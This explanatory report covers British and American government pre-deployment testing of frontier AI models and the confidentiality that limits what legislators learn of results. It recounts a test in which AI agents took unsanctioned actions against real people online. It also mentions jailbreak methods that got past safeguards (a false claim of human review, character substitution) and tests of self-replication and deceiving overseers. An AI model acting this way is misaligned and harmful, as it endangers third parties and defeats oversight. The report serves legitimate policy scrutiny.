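# Confidentiality limits on what AI safety institute testing reveals to lawmakers

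## Who tests AI models for governments, and who learns the results

The British and American governments each have a technical body that tests advanced AI models, often before the companies that build them, known as developers, release them to the public. Testing before release is called pre-deployment testing. The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one is part of the Department of Commerce and has had three names since 2023; from June 2025 until autumn 2026 it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers, and both accept limits on what they may disclose afterwards. Legislators in both countries are now debating whether to make pre-deployment testing compulsory, and they see much less of the results than the governments do.

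### The British institute

In April 2023 the UK government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce. That November, as it hosted the first global summit on AI safety, it made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute and kept it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), argued that the institute was needed because most testing of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also required very sensitive national security knowledge that only governments hold. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances.

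Ministers gave the institute no power over companies. DSIT said that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. That was still the position three years later. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's.

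Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the change of name to AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 and confirmed it in a letter to a Commons committee chair (Kyle, 2025). In his statement to the House (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), he said the team dealt with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, not with freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. He said the team had always had this focus, which is a slight overstatement, since the 2023 paper had listed bias and effects on democracy among the things the institute would test for. He also promised closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and others in the national security community.

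In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. At the end of November AISI's website still placed it in DSIT, though the page may just have been out of date.

DSIT budgeted £66 million for the AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. In October 2026 the Chancellor added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff.

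### The American center

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week as the British summit. It put the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the institute's job as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them.

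Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (MeriTalk, *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*). The center stayed in NIST and continued testing models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and the Department of Commerce has adopted the change in its communications. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

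According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's current job is to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including Chinese ones, and serves as industry's main point of contact in the federal government. Its role as industry's contact gives it an extra reason to keep companies' information confidential, because developers are free to stop bringing it their models.

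The American center has an annual allocation of $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. A director hired in April 2026 lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the government had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had also stopped publishing its research.

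The center also had no statute of its own in the summer of 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the center into law. Until such a bill passes, no founding act specifies whom the center should inform.

### What a test looks for

The two bodies test for roughly the same capabilities. They check whether a model can find weaknesses in software and break into a network, and whether it can help someone with little training past the difficult steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. AISI's evaluators also test autonomy (how far the model can act without a person directing it) and whether it can copy itself, deceive the people overseeing it or get round their attempts to intervene. They also attack the safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests,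 to see how much effort it takes to get past them.

An MP would learn almost nothing about these tests from an evening with a chatbot, partly because the models in pre-deployment tests are not yet on the market. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

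The public version of a model refuses dangerous requests, and a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked that time. Evaluators need a version with the safeguards reduced or removed to find out what the model could do without them. NIST reports that developers often provide one.

If the MP did get an answer about growing a pathogen, only a specialist could tell a working method from a plausible wrong one, and the specialists who can judge the worst cases often hold knowledge that the government keeps secret. A single conversation is also a very small sample, because a model that fails at the first attempt may succeed at the eighth. Evaluators can repeat a task many times and give the model software tools and hours to work.

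### From the evaluator to the public

Evaluators usually tell the developer about a finding first, because only the developer can fix the model. They then tell colleagues elsewhere in government. In Britain these include the National Cyber Security Centre and officials who work on AI risk. In the United States they include the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. Its members are national security experts from several agencies, and it gives regular feedback on the tests. Officials then decide what to tell ministers or, in the United States, the Commerce Secretary and the White House. Ministers decide most of what legislators hear. The public learns last, from a published report if there is one.

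People at each step shorten the finding, and they can also stop it. They have four main grounds for doing so.

Commercial confidentiality protects the developer's trade secrets, release plans and business information. A test report may reveal how a company built its safeguards, or that a new model exists and will be on sale in three weeks. Since companies hand over their models voluntarily, an institute that disclosed this information could lose its access.

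Security confidentiality covers two kinds of information. The first is dangerous detail, such as exactly how a model helped with a weapon, which would help other people do the same. The second is what the government can detect, which an adversary could use to avoid detection. Formal classification is the strictest form of this confidentiality, and it can apply from the start because CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments.

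Evaluators also keep their test questions secret so that the tests stay valid. If the questions and answers reach the internet, they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well because it was trained on the answers. A developer could also train a model for the test on purpose. Publishing a score without the questions avoids both problems, but readers then cannot judge whether the test was any good.

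The last ground is the protection of internal government advice. Officials argue that they can be frank with ministers only if their recommendations stay private, and freedom of information law in both countries allows for this. This ground protects officials' advice on how the government should respond to a result, and sometimes the draft in which they described the result.

These reasons for confidentiality last for different lengths of time. A release date is secret only until the release, while a method of attack may stay dangerous for years. Test questions need protection only while evaluators still use them. A reason that justifies withholding information the week before a launch can therefore be weak six months later, but outsiders can challenge it only if the government has stated it.

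DSIT left itself discretion over what to share from the beginning. In 2023 it promised to share the institute's findings "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, companies, other countries and the public, but it did not say who would decide what was appropriate.

An invented case shows the combined effect of the grounds for confidentiality. Suppose AISI tests a model a month before release. With the safeguards off, the model breaks into a simulated company network in six out of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for the developer's previous model. With the safeguards on, an expert needs four hours to get the same help from the model. The developer receives all these results and the full record of each attempt. The National Cyber Security Centre receives the method of attack. The minister reads half a page that names the company, gives the numbers and recommends asking for a delay.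 An MP who asks about the model hears that the institute tests leading models and shares its findings with developers. Some months later, a public summary covering many models reports that the best systems now break into simulated networks in more than half of attempts.

Officials had a respectable reason for each cut in this story. They removed the company's name to protect its business, the method to stop criminals from copying it, the network layout to keep the test reusable, and the recommendation because it was advice. Everything the MP and the public heard was true, but neither could tell from it whether the developer had strengthened the safeguards before release, or whether the minister had ever asked it to.

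### What a minister can see and a legislator cannot

Ministers learn about test results because the evaluators work for the government. Ministers can also read classified papers and ask follow-up questions the same day. In Britain, the link between evaluators and ministers has at times been direct. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

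Legislators have to ask the government for test results, and the government decides how to answer. British MPs can put written questions to ministers and call witnesses before select committees. Under the Osmotherly Rules, which are long-standing government guidance, civil servants who appear before those committees speak on behalf of their ministers and under their direction. Members of Congress have less direct access to the executive, because American cabinet secretaries do not sit in the legislature, but they have stronger powers, including subpoenas and control of the center's budget.

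Lawmakers can wait months even to meet AISI. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee that covers business and science, asked in July 2026 for its members to meet AISI as part of an inquiry into AI and work. The request was not confirmed until September, and the date then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". AISI appeared before the committee on 13 October, on a panel with senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

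A prime minister who wants to publish AISI's advice can do so within a day. On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The next day he read parts of the letter aloud to a committee of MPs, and the government published the whole letter that afternoon. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes the exchange with the committee. The directors warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said this was highly uncertain. They also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Advice to a prime minister is normally private, so the quick release suggests that the directors wrote the letter expecting it to be published. The passages Burnham read out described where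 the technology is heading and included no test results for any particular model.

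## What the testing agreements say about confidentiality

The public knows which companies have signed testing agreements with the American center and roughly what access those agreements give. But neither the center nor the companies appear to have published the text of any agreement, so outsiders cannot check whether a company may delay a report, cut a sentence from it or stop it. They have to infer the confidentiality terms from official announcements and from the standard contracts that NIST uses with other partners.

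### What the American government has announced

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, and would work with each company on research into measuring and reducing risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The announcement did not cover what the institute would publish or tell Congress.

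*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as "non-legally binding", which is what governments normally mean by "memorandum". But a memorandum can contain a binding clause among non-binding ones, and the parties can also sign a separate non-disclosure agreement. Without the text, outsiders cannot rule out either possibility.

The government has since renegotiated both memoranda. In May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The new versions follow Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the President's AI Action Plan. Officials did not say which clauses had changed, so the confidentiality terms could be tighter than in 2024, looser or the same.

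On 5 May 2026 the center announced further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for classified testing, and the developers supply models with weakened safeguards. Both practices affect who can learn the results. A company has an unusually strong reason to control information about a model with its safeguards off, because criminals would want that version most. Classified testing takes part of the decision about disclosure away from the company, since the developer cannot release a result that the government classifies, even a favorable one.

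NIST wrote that the agreements support "information-sharing" and a clear understanding of AI capabilities "in government". The announcement does not mention Congress.

Within a week, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters on 11 May that the announcement's link led to an error message and later redirected to the center's site. The department and the White House did not immediately respond to Reuters. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published after June, still described the removal as "without explanation".

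The deletion hid very little, because the announcement contained no confidentiality terms and NIST had also sent it out as an e-mail bulletin. The cause may simply have been a website reorganisation. But the announcement was the main official evidence available outside government of what the three companies had agreed to, and the department could take it down without giving a reason.

### Why the legal form matters

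American agencies can do joint research with companies under a contract called a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner both contribute staff, equipment or other resources, and the laboratory does not pay the partner. If the testing agreements were CRADAs, the government would have stronger grounds for refusing Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests, including requests for results that its own staff had produced.

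FOIA protects company secrets even without a CRADA. Its Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, and also confidential commercial information "obtained from a person", as quoted in a *Statutory Appendix* on the Supreme Court's website. A company's description of its own safeguards easily fits that wording, but a score that a government evaluator calculated on a government computer fits much less well, because the government did not obtain it from anyone.

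The CRADA statute, published by govinfo as *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*, protects both kinds of information. For secrets that come from the company, it forbids disclosure outright. These secrets are also exempt from release under FOIA, because Exemption 3 covers material that another statute requires agencies to withhold. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2025) lists the CRADA provision among the laws that courts have accepted for this purpose.

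Under the statute, the laboratory's director may protect information that the research itself produces if it would count as a trade secret or confidential commercial information had the company supplied it. The protection can last up to five years and can include an exemption from FOIA. An agency can allow up to 30 years for technology that needs longer to reach the market, and the statute gives nuclear technology as an example.

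Suppose the center tests a model under a CRADA. The company supplies a confidential paper explaining how its filters work, and the evaluators find that the filters fail in three of 20 attempts. The center could not release the paper while it remained confidential. The director could publish the failure rate or, if it met the test for commercial information, withhold it for five years. By then the company would have replaced the model many times. While the rate was withheld, the center could lawfully refuse to give it to a journalist, even if releasing it posed no danger.

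The agreements with the big developers appear not to be CRADAs. Officials called them memoranda in 2024 and again in 2026. The center did sign a CRADA in March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for working with confidential data, and it used the term in the headline of NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). Less than six weeks later, the announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI referred only to "agreements".

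The testing agreements could still be CRADAs, because the statute defines a CRADA by what the two sides contribute and not by its title. Under the agreements, the center contributes evaluators and the company contributes a model, which closely resembles the definition. A government lawyer defending a refusal to disclose might argue this, though it would be awkward to call a non-binding memorandum a research contract. If the argument failed, the center could still rely on Exemption 4 for material from companies and on classification for dangerous details. It would find it harder to withhold an unclassified score of its own on commercial grounds.

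### Who can hold up a report

NIST's CRADA template, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), gives some idea of the terms the agency considers normal. The company marks the information it considers proprietary, and NIST may use that information only for the agreed research. NIST may not share it without the company's written consent unless FOIA or another law requires disclosure. If someone requests the information, NIST must tell the company promptly.

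Before NIST publishes data from the project, the company gets 30 days to review the draft for proprietary information and ideas it could still patent. The company can therefore block the release of its own secrets, but the template does not let it block a finding that is merely embarrassing.

Useful findings can be hard to separate from confidential information. A draft might report that a filter failed because it checked only the first 2,000 words of each request. That would be the most useful finding in the draft, but it would also disclose how the company built its filter. The company could reasonably ask NIST to cut it, leaving only a statement that the filter sometimes failed. Because the company has 30 days to review a draft, an evaluation that finished two weeks before a launch could not be published until after the launch, unless the company finished its review early.

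Under another clause in the template, the confidentiality terms do not change federal employees' existing rights and obligations on communicating with Congress, reporting wrongdoing to an inspector general, or whistleblowing. But the clause does not require NIST to tell Congress anything, so a committee would have to learn that a result existed before it could ask for it.

A developer's agreement might differ from the template on any of these points, and even a CRADA can list exceptions in an appendix. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI has a right to review the center's reports, how long a review may last or whether the company can veto publication. It is also unclear whether their agreements contain the clause on Congress.

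NIST has written more open terms for another testing programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which studies how chatbots behave when people use them for tasks such as planning meals. The *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* lets NIST publish anonymised results and conversation logs at its own discretion and gives the company no period to review them. The company can leave on 30 days' notice, but NIST may keep using the responses it collected before then.

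The comparison is limited because a meal planner's mistakes are much less sensitive than a model's help with a pathogen, and because the ARIA agreement rules out using the tests for oversight or certification. A developer might accept these terms for a chatbot but refuse them for an unreleased model. Still, the ARIA agreement shows that NIST can write a testing agreement that lets the government decide whether to publish.

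### The British approach

The British government has published memoranda of understanding with AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. These are broad statements of cooperation on subjects such as public services and security research. Terms of access, by contrast, would settle which version of a model AISI receives, who may handle it, what happens to the results and whether the developer sees a report before publication. An MP could not tell from a memorandum whether a company can delay one of AISI's reports.

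In its 2023 founding paper for the institute, DSIT set out to create channels for sharing information "on a voluntary basis" and subject to existing privacy and data rules. It also said the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" between AI companies, because competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what they can tell each other. A company might tell the institute about a weakness that it would not describe to a rival, and the institute could then warn other companies without naming the source.

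The trusted intermediary argument is a good reason to keep secrets from competitors, but it applies less well to Parliament, because MPs do not compete with AI developers. However, MPs usually meet in public, and anything a minister tells the House reaches competitors within minutes. The argument therefore supports briefing a committee in private more than it supports withholding the information altogether.

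The British and American bodies also test models together, which complicates the question of consent. In September 2025, NIST (2025) described work with OpenAI and Anthropic that the center had done in partnership with AISI. A finding from joint work could fall under each government's agreement with the company and the arrangement between the two governments. If one agreement allowed publication and another did not, officials would presumably follow the stricter one.

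### Does confidentiality buy access?

The main argument for commercial confidentiality is that an institute could lose its access to new models if it disclosed a company's secrets. The government and the legislators who depend on it would then know less than they do now.

The evidence for this argument is indirect. The number of developers with American testing agreements rose from two in August 2024 to five in May 2026, so companies are evidently willing to take part on the present terms. They also lend the center models without safeguards, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected the details to leak. Leaving may be easy, since NIST's standard CRADA lets either side end the contract on 30 days' notice. But none of this shows that companies would refuse more open terms. Much stronger evidence would be a case in which a developer withdrew after an institute disclosed something against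 the developer's wishes, but officials did not cite one when they announced the agreements.

Companies also have reasons to stay that do not depend on secrecy. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) quotes Ronald Lewis of the security firm Black Duck, who argued that taking part signals responsibility and stimulates demand for security products. Companies may also gain a say in what counts as a safe model.

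Leaving the agreements has probably become riskier too. Axios noted that the May 2026 agreements came a day after reports that the White House was considering stricter oversight of new models. The administration later imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. If a company stopped cooperating because the center had told a Senate committee about a failure rate, it would strengthen the case for compulsory testing.

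However, Transformer reported that the center played only a peripheral part in those decisions, and that AI companies have no legal duty to listen to it. A developer might conclude that it needs the White House's goodwill but not the center's. The threat to withdraw is probably weaker than it was in 2024, but the center still has reason to take it seriously.

Critics reply that a company that can withdraw from testing also gains influence over what the public learns. An institute that wants access to a company's next model has a reason to avoid upsetting that company. SecureWorld says more generally that voluntary processes companies help shape tend to reflect the companies' interests as well as the public's.

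The September 2025 announcement gives this reply some support. When the center's tests led OpenAI and Anthropic to improve their security, NIST directed readers to the companies' own blog posts for the details. In Anthropic's case, the tests had shown that a user could get past the safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses. These details are useful, but a company has much more reason to write about a problem it has solved than about one it has decided not to fix, so a lawmaker who relied on such posts would mostly read about successes.

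Transformer found that OpenAI's technical document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AISI discovered and none from the American center. It took this as a sign that AISI had been better at the work, which may well be right, since AISI has far more money and staff. But the companies write these documents, and they may have left out problems the center found, perhaps because the findings were classified. A member of Congress deciding whether to increase the center's budget would want to know which explanation is true, but could not tell from these documents.

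This evidence shows that the public relies on the tested company for the details, which could happen even if everyone involved acted in good faith. None of it shows that a company has suppressed a result.

The companies' own promises do little to get test results to lawmakers. Leading developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how well they had kept them. The paper gave OpenAI credit for sharing information with government because the company gives the US institute its new models before and after release. That is a fair reading of a promise to share with the government, but a company could keep that promise fully without any legislator seeing a test result.

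## What the two institutes have published

Both institutes publish some of their test results, so legislators can read those without asking a minister or a company. An aggregate report pools results from many models without linking each result to a named model, while a named-model report identifies the model, so readers can connect a result to a company and a release date. The British institute began with aggregate reports and has moved towards named ones. The American center's evaluations name the model, but since mid-2025 they have all been of Chinese models.

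### The British aggregate reports

AISI published its first test results in May 2024, six months after it opened. Its researchers had spent April testing publicly available models, which they did not name, on cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomy and safeguards. The main finding about safeguards, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), was that even basic jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) worked. AISI mentioned in passing that it had also tested a model before its release, and promised to share more "in due course".

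By October 2024, AISI had reported results for four models and carried out "several" pre-deployment tests, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. So the public had results only for models already available to the public, and none from the pre-deployment tests, which outsiders could not repeat.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* followed on 18 December 2025. It draws on two years of tests on more than 30 systems. Until then AISI had shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

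For most tasks, evaluators gave each model ten attempts and took the average success rate. They compared scores in chemistry and biology with those of people who had PhDs or similar experience. Software graded many of the answers, and human experts attacked the safeguards by hand.

In AISI's tests, the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from under 9% in late 2023. They completed software tasks that take a person an hour more than 40% of the time, up from under 5%. Non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. On 11 simplified tasks related to self-replication, such as buying computing power, the best success rate rose from under 5% to over 60%. The testers also found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of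 harmful requests, for every system they tested.

AISI cautioned that success in a controlled task may not carry over to the real world. It also said the tests may understate what models can do, because evaluators did not always use enough time or computing power to draw out the models' best performance.

A legislator can see from these figures that the risks are growing quickly, and a committee deciding whether to increase AISI's budget might not need much more. But AISI did not identify any model or company. It said it wanted to illustrate trends and not to compare developers, which describes the report's purpose but doesn't explain the secrecy. It gave a more specific reason for withholding the details of its high-risk tests, which was to prevent misuse.

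AISI's charts place each model at its original release date, even when the evaluators tested a later version. They received some versions before release or with different safeguards from those that customers got. A point on a chart may therefore describe a version that was never available to customers, and readers cannot tell which points those are.

AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions of the report. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also called it "a regular publication". No second edition had appeared on AISI's list of publications by 26 October 2026.

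One of the Trends Report's main figures was out of date within months. The report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In February 2026, AISI's internal estimate fell to 4.7 months, which means task length would grow almost sixfold in a year rather than nearly threefold. AISI published the new estimate in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), so the government had it for about three months before MPs could read it.

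### What a chart without names leaves out

One chart in the Trends Report compares the safeguards of two leading systems, called Model A and Model B, that came out six months apart. An expert attacker looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each model to answer requests about biological misuse. The attacker found one for Model A in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Model B required a new attack and more than seven hours, which AISI put at about 40 times as long.

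An MP can learn from this that some safeguards are far stronger than others, and that the stronger set still failed within a working day. But the MP cannot tell whether the same company built both models. The difference in the chart could mean that one company greatly improved its safeguards in six months, or only that one of two companies takes safeguards more seriously.

The UK government told the press that the time needed had risen "between model generations", which suggests progress over time. AISI had described only "two leading systems". Another AISI chart shows two recent models, also unnamed, that needed very different amounts of expert time for the same kind of request. AISI warned that progress on safeguards can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems are measured. The press release therefore went further than the published evidence, because the 40-fold difference could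 be a difference between companies.

A committee would also need Model A's name to find out whether the model was still on sale when the report came out, whether its developer had fixed the weakness, and whether the company had told customers that its safeguards were strong. Without the name, the committee wouldn't know which chief executive to invite. The date of the test would show whether the developer knew about the problem before release.

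Security is a reasonable argument for leaving out the model's name, since naming a model that is vulnerable to a ten-minute attack would attract attackers to it. But the weakness was already public, so some attackers presumably knew about it, and the argument no longer applies once the company fixes the problem or withdraws the model.

AISI has made the case for naming companies, at least indirectly. In October 2024, it put verifying companies' claims first in its list of the benefits of independent testing, and nobody can use an anonymous result to verify a particular company's claim.

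### Named reports on American models

The British and American institutes jointly published their first reports on named models, covering Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The AI Security Institute lists both as joint pre-deployment evaluations. The institutes tested the models before release but published the reports afterwards, so legislators could not have used the reports to question the decision to release. Both companies had signed American testing agreements that August, which shows that those agreements, in their original form, allowed a named report.

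Judging by the titles and summaries on its list, AISI did not publish another report about a named American model for 11 months. Then, in November 2025, it reported on whether three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, were aligned, meaning that they behaved as their developer intended.

The most detailed report came in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on the 7th. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second test used a cyber range, or simulated network, called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos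 Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI added that the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

The charts in this report also name older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out during the period the Trends Report covers. In December, AISI had published cyber range results that gave each model its own row but did not name the models. It is unclear what changed. The companies may have agreed to the naming, or the results may have stopped being sensitive once newer models were on sale. Either way, AISI evidently had no permanent objection to naming models in this kind of test.

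Even a model's name may not identify which version was tested. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" six times out of ten. It also finished a second range, which the earlier version had never completed, three times out of ten. An MP who quoted the April results in June would have been citing results for the earlier version.

Because these results identify the models by name, both sides could use them in a public argument about Mythos. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, and some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) set out the dispute. AISI's figures give each side a little support. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, but within weeks AISI found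 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished it in three attempts out of ten.

AISI publicly named models again in August, after one of its tests went wrong. On 28 July it had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for some, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Neither model was sold in the configuration AISI tested, and AISI urged caution in interpreting the incident.

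The AISI reports from 2026 that name American models are mostly about cyber-attacks and misbehaviour. AISI lists no report from that year that names a leading model and covers how much it helps with biological weapons. There may be good security reasons for this, but it leaves MPs knowing much more about the risk of hacking from particular models than about the risk of a pandemic.

### Named reports on Chinese models

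CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". The results were clearly politically useful to his department, but that does not make them wrong.

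In December 2025, CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released five weeks earlier. The model was the strongest from China at that point, but it solved 40% of the tasks in one set of cyber challenges, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) tried to measure how far China was behind the United States in AI. It used nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the scores with a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results and compared DeepSeek with earlier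 American models. DeepSeek's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The gap was only about two months by DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI published the two sets of results side by side. It had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the scores, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on those. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on the main cyber benchmark from a subset of the tasks, which weakens the comparison. Still, this was a real check on a developer's claims, and CAISI could not have calculated the gap without names and release dates.

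The fullest official American figures on American models appear in a report on a Chinese one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is about a model from Z.ai, another Chinese company, but an appendix gives scores for three American models as a comparison. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits for a browser component (ExploitBench) | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 21.4 |
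| Capture-the-flag challenges (CTF-Archive) | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 39.3 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 41.7 |

CAISI ran these tests with the American models' filters and other system-level safeguards switched off. It then tested the safeguards that customers get with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it did not list Mythos Preview among the models in those tests. A member of Congress can therefore learn how well Mythos Preview writes exploits without its filters, but not how well the filters work.

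GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, is an open-weight model, which means the public can download the numbers that make it work. CAISI finished its assessment of the model on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). It found that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks, although it refused most openly malicious requests. CAISI pointed out that anyone running the model on their own computers could remove its safeguards anyway.

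AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and, like CAISI, found that the model's abilities in narrow cyber tasks were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 did a little worse on AISI's cyber ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the gap between the best open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. The earlier estimate came from internal tests of models that AISI did not name.

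On 23 July the two institutes published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a week after the model's release and four days before its weights were due to be published. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model reached step 17 of the range "The Last Ones" on average and finished it once in ten attempts. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The best models did so in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

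The institutes called these results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how the company hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability relied on a single benchmark. They named the Chinese models but referred to the American ones only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which had reached step 28.5 on average.

### Does an agreement make a named report less likely?

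This pattern may exist because governments report most freely on companies with which they have no agreement. Such a company has no confidentiality terms to enforce and no future access to withdraw. If its model is open-weight, the government can test it without the company's help, as CAISI did when it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own servers.

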